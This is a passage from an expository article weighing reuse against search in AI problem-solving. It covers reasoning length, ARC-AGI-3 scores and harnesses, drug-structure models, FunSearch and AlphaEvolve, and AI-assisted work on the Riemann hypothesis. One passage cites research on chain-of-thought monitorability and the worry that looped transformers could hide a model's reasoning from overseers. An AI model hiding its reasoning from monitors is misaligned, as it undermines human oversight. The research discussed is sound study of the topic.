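| New strategies | Ordinary motion | Special starts that make the motion repeat exactly | Mostly failed |

Performance still fell as the harder and combined problems became more complex. The pattern fits a model that reuses learned procedures by recombining them. The failures on new strategies are the best support here for the view that unfamiliar problems need more than reuse. However, the test measured what carried over from earlier training, so it doesn't show what the model would have found with thousands of new attempts and a checker.

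### More steps without more candidates

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, one after another. This limits how many steps it can complete when each step depends on the one before. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that models get around this limit by using their written reasoning as a scratchpad.

Suppose a network has 60 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. A single pass can complete at most 60 steps in sequence, but a model that writes 1,000 tokens can complete up to 60,000. The exact numbers depend on what one layer can do, but the general result is a theorem, given a standard but unproved assumption of complexity theory. For some problems, such as following objects through a list of rearrangements, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can give the right answer in one pass for lists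 of every length. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any calculation that an ordinary program can finish in a reasonable time.

Tracking a ball under one of five cups as someone shuffles them involves no search, because each swap has exactly one correct result. Long multiplication involves no search either, and the same may be true of much of what o1-preview wrote when decoding the rarer ciphers.

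Models make mistakes long before the theoretical limit. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, it has about an even chance of completing 23 steps without an error. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Siu Ming Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state, and found that unaided accuracy fell below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. Training on examples of the ideal length raised accuracy by less than three percentage points. On one of the tasks, models scored 17% to 42% with written reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with tools. The tools helped by tracking the state reliably, which also doesn't involve comparing candidates.

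So an improvement from longer reasoning doesn't by itself show that search helped. Nguyen and Trinh's comparison of two copies of Qwen3.8-27B gives better evidence. With the same limit on reasoning, the copy trained partly on tidy explanations solved far fewer grids than the copy trained on reasoning that kept its detours, which suggests that the model needed to explore as well as calculate.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

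The amount of written reasoning a problem needs also changes between model generations. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) tested models on maths problems that they had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. He estimated how long a person would take to solve the problems that each model gets right half the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this was 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, it would reach nearly nine minutes by late 2026.

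Greenblatt had also found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improves these immediate answers. The repetition gives the model more tokens to process before it answers but adds no new information or candidate solutions, so the extra computation helps without any visible search.

The trend is connected to how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models that predict text better (those with lower perplexity) are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that some changes to the network's design help too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) found the same strong correlation in evidence collected from several sources in December.

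One possible design change is the *looped transformer*, which runs the same layers several times for each token and so performs more sequential steps without writing anything. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way. Some people worried that its reasoning would become invisible. Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of an article by AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, quotes Pachocki's reply that current leading models, including Astra, have less than twice the sequential depth of GPT-4. If so, a large increase in steps per token can't explain how much better these models are than GPT-4.

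Raschka thinks Astra's reasoning is shorter because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He compares two GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Sol. Luna needs about 80% more tokens than Sol to perform similarly. If he is right, better training reduces the search needed for a given problem by improving the first proposal, as it did in Jones's Hex networks. A stronger model could still need to backtrack on harder problems.

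A language model that answers without written reasoning may still search by comparing possible answers internally, as Leela's network does with lines of play in chess. But a single pass allows only a short calculation, so it can't contain the tens of thousands of tokens of exploration that o3 wrote per attempt. Any search within it must be much smaller or rely heavily on results already stored in the weights.

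### Where the habit of checking comes from

Models already try ideas and check them before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues drew 2,048 samples from a base model for the hardest questions in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and selected correct solutions. These tended to be long, and in them the model reviewed its own work. Other research they cite also traces this behaviour to the base model. The obvious source is the training text, in which people work through problems, notice mistakes and start again, though recent text may also include the output of earlier reasoning models.

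Reinforcement learning then makes reasoning models check their work much more often, because solutions with good checking are more likely to be right. The models learned to check from human examples, but checking their work on an unfamiliar problem still gives them information that wasn't in those examples.

As with the blicket detector, reasoning models reuse a method of searching but still have to run a new search on each problem. It is a mistake to credit their success to reuse or search alone, since human text supplies many of the ideas they try and part of the method for testing them.

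## Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. Nobody tells the player what the controls do, what the objects are or how to win, whereas someone solving a maths problem or a grid puzzle at least knows what kind of answer to give. As with the blicket detector, the player has to find these things out by acting, and then use what it has learned to reach a goal.

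### How the games work

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the format. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Each game uses some of seven possible actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between actions, so quick reflexes don't help. Language models get the grid as text and a short prompt to win, with no explanation of how.

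In a public game called cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. To complete a level, the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before dipping it. Every game has several levels. The first is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

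The designers tried to make it hard to reuse knowledge of other games. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they required each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. To compare two games in the collection, they asked whether one program could play both and be at most half as long as two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This test of novelty is more exact than those in most studies, but it doesn't measure how far a game is from a model's training data. The games still draw on basic knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist and fall.

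The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 secret, half of them for testing commercial models and half for its competition. The secret games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it without having seen it before. When the foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, although a typical person would fail some of them.

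### Counting actions

A player's score depends on how many actions it takes. Suppose the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a actions. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed that level. The AI's score for the level is then

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

or zero if it doesn't complete the level. The limit of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the result. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with five levels is

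E = (S₁ + 2S₂ + 3S₃ + 4S₄ + 5S₅) / 15.

This made-up example shows an AI that completes four of the five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 3 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 4.42, so the AI gets 4.42 / 15, or about 29%, for this game. It could not have scored more than 10 / 15, or 67%, however efficiently it played the first four levels, because the foundation caps a game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. The total score is the average over all the games.

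Because of the squaring, an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. When the foundation tests commercial models, it ends the run if a model takes five times as many actions as the baseline, at which point the level would be worth 4%.

Only actions in the game count toward the score. Trial and error in the game therefore hurts a model's score, but the model can reason, search or run calculations between moves for any length of time without affecting it. A player can keep its action count low by guessing the rules well or by working out the consequences of many possible moves before making one, and the score doesn't show which method it used.

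Blind search does badly in these games. The designers ran a million random actions on each game to confirm that random play never solved a level after the first. In a 2025 preview competition, the winning program used a small network that learned which actions would change the screen and scored 12.58%. The runner-up built a map of the screens it had seen and scored 6.71%. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a win.

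### Below one per cent

When the full test came out in March 2026, the best commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by completing only the first level of about one game in thirteen at human speed.

The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and describes three common failures in 160 of their recorded games and reasoning traces.

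Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what the action was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had observed another key apply paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to turn the container and then dip it.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game called ls20 as Breakout, an arcade game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and wasted actions testing that idea. Models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong. Reusing knowledge made the problem harder here, as the preference for OR rules did on the blicket detector.

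Finally, a model could complete a level without a correct theory of why its actions worked. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while acting on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking the targets and never recovered.

ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and acted on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced a wider range of theories, often including the right one, but didn't commit to it. In a game called ar25, GPT-5.5 described the mirror effect that the game is based on, then went back to considering Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

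Both failures look like weak search over hypotheses, since Opus 4.7 considered too few and GPT-5.5 did not keep the one that fit. These descriptions call for some caution because AI coding agents did much of the analysis before a person checked it. GPT-5.5's reasoning was also recorded in a special test mode, as it wasn't visible in the scored runs. Both models also faced a simpler problem that they could do nothing about.

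### What the models had forgotten

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, despite its high score on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty to the harness.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to interpret the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record held at most 42 grids, and a model a hundred moves into a game could no longer see how the game began.

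OpenAI changed two settings that it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called *compaction*, summarised the older part of the record instead of deleting it when the record got too long. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

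Both settings only let the model keep what it has already found out, without giving it a new method of search or any information about the games. So lost memory explains a good deal of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure, and it may also explain why GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering which game it was playing. It explains less well why Opus 4.7 held on to wrong theories. OpenAI didn't report the effect of each setting separately, so the improvement might come mostly from one of them.

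OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted the change. According to The Decoder, he considers such settings fair if they are general-purpose and available to every customer. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies are less even when each uses its own settings, and asked for settings and costs to be reported clearly.

A harness can also contain much more specific help. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that lets a model run Python code to search and analyse the record of its past actions. In a variant of one public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The foundation concluded that the models could read the grids well enough, and that a harness built around a few games doesn't reliably help with others. But the foundation also reports that the Duke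 team had worked with three other games, so the harness helped with at least one new game.

### GPT-6 Astra and the December scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the score and total cost at each reasoning effort setting. The table gives the costs to the nearest $100.

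| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

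The adapter raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. In the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time, since the model could remember its conclusions instead of working them out again.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. But the article's title overstates the harness's role, because the better model and the better memory each made a large difference. With the standard harness, Astra still scored 62.7%, about 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. When both models kept their reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the secret ones.

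By December, several models were close to the maximum score. The first row below repeats GPT-6 Astra's scores from September. In the other rows, the standard-harness scores come from Faisal and the best scores come from ARC Prize's results table.

| Model | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
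| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The OpenAI and Google models got their best scores with an adapter. ARC Prize's table doesn't specify the harness for Fable 5.2's best score.

Many other models still scored very low, including some that were good at the grid puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A DeepSeek model from October scored 78.1% on the first and 5.8% on the second. Inferring a rule from a few examples evidently isn't enough for a game where the player also has to produce the examples, keep track of them and find the goal. Lost memory may also explain part of these gaps, since the table doesn't list the harness for these models either.

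Small models can do much better with software built for the games. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the foundation's offline competition with 72.56%. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using nine hours on one graphics card. Its agents test their ideas about a game with short batches of actions and keep a permanent record of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts. This is an explicit search over hypotheses. The system has no separately trained policy for exploring.

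More help from programmers doesn't always improve the result. ARC Prize's account of an earlier round of prizes describes a Tufa Labs system in which the model writes its own code. The team kept the surrounding software simple, found that hand-made tools hurt performance, and credited its progress to better base models and the use of images.

### How Astra played

With the standard harness, Astra's notes show some of its reasoning. For each game, it invented a compact notation, somewhat like algebra, to record the objects, their positions, the rules and any unfinished plans. In one game, the note "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists three changes to make in order, where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts. In another, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that on turn 5 the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

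Notes like these solve the problem Opus 4.7 had with cd82. They combine observations about what each control does into a model of the game, then turn that model into a sequence of actions.

At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that a leading model's results tended toward all or nothing. Once a model worked out how a game operated, it generally played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could complete.

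The comparison with people is slightly uneven. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they took, and pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than thinking about it. Models aren't told how the foundation scores them either, but they can reason at length between moves. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra may have done in its reasoning some of the experiments that people do on the screen.

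This is easiest to see in another harness, PRO-LONG, which gave Astra an isolated workspace where it could write and run programs. For each game, Astra built its own tools, including programs to read the board, models of how the game works, search algorithms and planners. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then one for combat and another to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

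A system with these tools can try a sequence of moves in its own copy of the game, and discard the sequence if it doesn't lead to a win, without taking an action that counts. If the real game then departs from the prediction, the copy is wrong and the system can correct it. Astra could therefore search over hypotheses about the rules and, once it had the rules, carry out outcome search as a chess engine does. Unlike a chess engine, whose programmers supply the rules and the search procedure, Astra worked out the rules and wrote the search procedure itself.

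Astra did not need the tools to score highly, since it reached 99.9% with the adapter, which adds only memory. ARC Prize reports what Astra built in PRO-LONG but gives no score for it, so we cannot tell how much the programs helped. It also notes that the human testers had no code or scratch pad.

### Reasoning effort "none"

With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the setting called "none", 34 points more than its best score with the standard harness. If this setting prevented the model from reasoning, the score would be strong evidence that search is unnecessary, because Astra would have solved almost every new game by responding immediately to each screen.

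ARC Prize doesn't define the setting, but the name suggests that the model does no hidden reasoning before it replies. If so, the model could still write out an analysis and a plan in its visible reply, and the adapter could carry these forward. The network could also still compare options internally, as Leela's chess network does.

With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at "none" but only 17.5% at "low", which is a reason to suspect that it still reasoned in some form at "none". If that setting had turned reasoning off entirely, it should have scored lowest. Perhaps at "none" the model did its thinking in the visible reply, where it could keep it as notes, while at "low" it did more of its thinking in hidden reasoning that the harness then deleted. The published figures don't include the text that would confirm this guess.

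The costs don't settle the matter. "None" was the most expensive setting with both harnesses, which is surprising if it switches reasoning off. With the adapter, however, the cost rose at every step down from "max". A model that thinks less before each move may make more moves, and each move adds to the cost.

So the 96.7% doesn't show that Astra can play unfamiliar games without reasoning, let alone without search. Reasoning effort mattered little once the model could remember. Scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. However, scores so close to the maximum leave little room for differences to appear.

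### Planning in a predictable world

In the board games, programs planned using rules that people had given them. In ARC-AGI-3, a system must also discover the rules and the goal. Astra's notes and programs contain explicit plans for reaching that goal. Of the evidence so far, this is the clearest case of outcome search accompanying success on unfamiliar problems.

It is harder to show that the planning caused the success. The foundation varied the harness and the reasoning setting, but neither comparison removes only the planning. A written plan also doesn't show whether the model compared it with others or produced it at the first attempt. On many game levels, the right moves may be obvious to someone who understands the rules. The low number of actions is equally consistent with a model that searched at length in its reasoning and one that knows so much about how games tend to work that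 its early guesses are usually right.

Familiarity with similar games may also have helped. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train models on large numbers of similar games, and the public examples had been available for more than five months when Astra came out. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did this. Such training is less useful because the secret games work differently from the public ones, but both sets use the same grid and the same few controls, and both get harder after an easy first level.

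The games also suit planning unusually well. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. As in chess, a program with the right rules can look far ahead without error. Each game also has a fixed goal, and a player who makes a mistake can often undo it or restart the level. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. In a negotiation or a hospital, a plan of the same length would depend on how other people respond, and one wrong early prediction could make the remaining steps useless.

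## Scientific and mathematical problems outside the training data

The designers of each ARC-AGI-3 game know its solution, but a chemist studying a new drug molecule or a mathematician working on an unproved conjecture may face a problem whose answer nobody knows. Some AI systems for such problems use a trained network to predict an answer directly, while others propose many answers and test them.

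### Drug molecules unlike those in the training data

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. *Co-folding models*, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a small molecule, called a *ligand*, attached to it. They learn from structures that laboratories have worked out.

In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), Škrinjar and colleagues tested these models on Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 structures that became public after the models' training data ended. The models' accuracy fell as the structures became less similar to their closest match in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the models had largely memorised how ligands sit in their pockets.

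*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) describes a more exact measure of novelty than most studies have. A ligand's similarity score is near the maximum if it matches a training ligand in chemical features, shape and binding site, and lower if the two bind at different places on the protein.

*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports how four models performed on 90 ligands from the least familiar group. Each model made 25 predictions per ligand and gave each one a confidence score.

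| Model | Average success of the 25 predictions | Success of the most confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 25.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 21.8% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 18.0% | 15.6% |

Choosing the most confident of 25 predictions is a small search in which the model scores its own candidates. It helped two models slightly and the other two not at all. These differences amount to at most three of the 90 ligands, so chance could explain them. But the search clearly didn't solve the problem. As with KataGo and the ring of stones, generating more candidates helps little if the network that scores them is unreliable in unfamiliar cases. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes using the agreement among a model's 25 structures, rather than its confidence, as a sign of accuracy. This resembles the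 vote among programs on grid puzzles.

Low accuracy on unfamiliar ligands doesn't prove that the wrong answers are copies of remembered ones, because the benchmark measures how similar the true structure is to the training data, not how similar the model's prediction is, as *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* points out. It also matters whether the protein or the ligand is the familiar part. *MIRAGE* (2026) examines a related task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds, and reports that accuracy depended on whether the protein's family was in the training data, while familiar ligands gave no advantage. In unfamiliar protein families, one model did somewhat better on new ligands than on familiar ones.

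### Materials and planets

A test can also be less novel than it looks. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2025), Li and colleagues ran more than 700 tests of models that predict the properties of materials. In a typical test, they trained a model only on materials without a particular element, then tested it on materials containing that element. The models did well on most of these tests.

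Li and colleagues then checked where the test materials lay in the space of features that the models use. In the tests with good results, most of the materials were in regions that the training data covered well, so the models were *interpolating*, or filling gaps between known cases. On materials outside those regions, the models did badly, and more training data or longer training barely helped or even made the results worse.

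So by reusing human knowledge, AI systems can solve many problems that people would call new. A good score on a test of "new" problems is therefore weak evidence about whether a system can solve problems far from everything in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues asked whether accurate prediction leads a network to the underlying law, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted the next positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation explains all of these paths. The force between two bodies is

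F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

The researchers trained the network a little further to predict forces. They then described its predictions using *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits the numbers. The formulas it found were not Newton's and differed between samples of solar systems. The network had apparently learned ways to continue particular kinds of orbit rather than a single law. Similarly, Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' paths well in the early 1600s but had no law of gravitation.

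This failure doesn't show that a system needs search to find the law, because predicting the next position never required the law. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data from the real solar system, then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit the forces it had learned. The search recovered Newton's law of gravitation, but people had already supplied much of the physics by designing the network around several assumptions, including Newton's second and third laws of motion.

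### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

In the card game SET, each card has four attributes, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every attribute, they are all alike or all different. You can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without any three forming a set. Mathematicians call such a collection a *cap set*, and ask how large it can be with more attributes. With eight attributes, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards, far too many to test every possible collection.

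DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), works on such problems in a loop:

1. People write a basic program for the problem and an evaluator that scores its results.
2. The software picks a few high-scoring programs from its store and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a new program in light of those examples.
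4. The evaluator runs the new program. If it works, it goes into the store with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

For cap sets, the language model writes only a function that gives each card a priority. Fixed code then goes through the cards in that order and adds each one that doesn't complete a set with those already chosen. FunSearch also keeps several separate groups of programs to pursue different approaches, and periodically replaces the programs in the weaker groups with programs from the stronger ones.

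With eight attributes, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards, while the largest that people had found had 496. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, and a run could involve around a million programs. If each run has the same chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten runs would reach 512 is about one in four.

AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) uses the same basic loop with stronger models and can change whole programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels takes 7² = 49 for a 4 × 4 grid.

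Novikov and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve without its evolutionary part, so that the model always started from the original program and could not build on its best attempts. The results were worse, as they were when the researchers used only a small language model or left the background information out of the prompt. So building on the best attempts helped, even though the same kind of model wrote them, but the search also depended on good proposals.

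People choose the problem and write the evaluator that defines what counts as better, so the loop, like program search on grid puzzles, isn't outcome search.

### A new bound after 650 failed ideas

FunSearch needs a score for every attempt, but an unfinished proof has no built-in score. Two results from 2026 show how a language model can still work on proofs. Both concern the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Each point where the function equals zero adds detail to the pattern of the primes. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on a single vertical line.

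As partial progress toward the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians have proved lower bounds on the proportion of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line. Over decades they raised this bound to 41.6%. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%, and published an unusually detailed account of the process.

The ideas Claude combined came from human mathematicians. In 1973, Montgomery introduced techniques for studying the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, but they worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Aryan, and later Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, found ways to use them without that assumption. Claude combined their results with a paper Bombieri published in 2000.

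It did so with a *quadratic form*, an algebraic expression that can be positive in some directions and negative in others. Zeros on the line contribute positive directions, and zeros off the line contribute negative ones. Claude then used an inequality to put a lower bound on the number of positive directions. A simple inequality of this kind shows that if a list of positive and negative numbers adds up to 12, and their squares add up to 48, then at least 12² / 48 = 3 of the numbers must be positive. Anthropic's mathematicians think the important step was deciding to treat the positive and negative directions together.

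Claude reached this idea indirectly, while working on the Riemann hypothesis itself. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked it to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. They wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

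The numerical checks served some of the same purpose as the evaluator in FunSearch. A proposed inequality that fails for zeros whose positions are already known is false, so Claude could drop it without trying to prove it. After finding the result, Claude had some of the copies look for counterexamples, re-prove the result from scratch and search 54 papers to see whether someone had already published it.

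Sumner mostly contributed encouragement, such as "keep going". This seems to have mattered because Claude was sceptical that it could make progress. Anthropic suggests that Claude had learned from its training data how hard open problems are and how limited AI models are. If so, inherited knowledge was a hindrance here, as it was with the preference for OR rules on the blicket detector. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the argument and wrote a shorter version for experts, and Claude worked with another employee to produce a version that a computer could check.

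The result involves both reuse and search, as defined here. Every main ingredient was in the published literature, and Claude had to reject many ideas before it found a combination that worked. Anthropic's account doesn't compare Claude with a model that had the same computation but could not reject ideas, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed. Still, the 650 failures make it unlikely that Claude could have found the answer immediately.

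### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof either. On November 20, about three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

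He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Williams estimates in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that this is more Lean code than people had ever written. The next day, Lean's users certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accept it.

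The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov developed in the 1960s for a related problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, you construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a tenfold zero, the equation has at most ten solutions.

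Repeated zeros are closely connected with derivatives, and an equivalent for whole numbers is hard to find. Alpöge and Claude got a similar effect from a long chain of operations called *theta lifts*. To handle the primes up to some number X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

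Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to the right setting for those ideas in the real one. Claude then took over more of the work. Alpöge had been learning possible tools for the problem since he was a student, but he had little command of some of the mathematics Claude used.

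The timeline of the claimed proof starts on October 6 with an OpenAI result related to Stepanov's method and ends on November 16. So the proof drew on recent AI work as well as human mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

Much less information is available about what Alpöge and Claude tried and discarded, because Alpöge published a rough timeline that Claude had put together, not a list of failed attempts like the one for the August result. He recalls "incredible confusion" and mentions a definite switch, on October 20, to a function that picks out the powers of primes. The length of the original proof also suggests that the route was far from direct. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at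 Anthropic, posted a version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that both versions are correct.

Few people, if any, understand the whole proof yet. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, with help from three AI models. By late November, the guide derived the hypothesis from thirteen simpler statements that it had not yet proved, although the Lean version proves everything. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that he didn't understand the proof yet, but that a computer is far pickier about proofs than he is.

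A long computer-checked proof doesn't always contain new mathematics. In its account of formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic explains that only the verification was new, because people had already proved the theorem. That task mostly involved reusing a known argument, whereas there was no known argument for the Riemann hypothesis to translate.

### A record search on a surface from 2006

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows more clearly which part came from people and which from computation. An elliptic curve is defined by an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians want to know its *rational points*, the solutions in which x and y are both fractions or whole numbers.

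For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5, because 27 − 2 = 25. A standard construction turns this point into another, x = 129/100, y = 383/1000 (up to a change of sign), and can be repeated forever. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points you need to produce all but at most finitely many of its rational points. This curve has rank 1. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are very rare.

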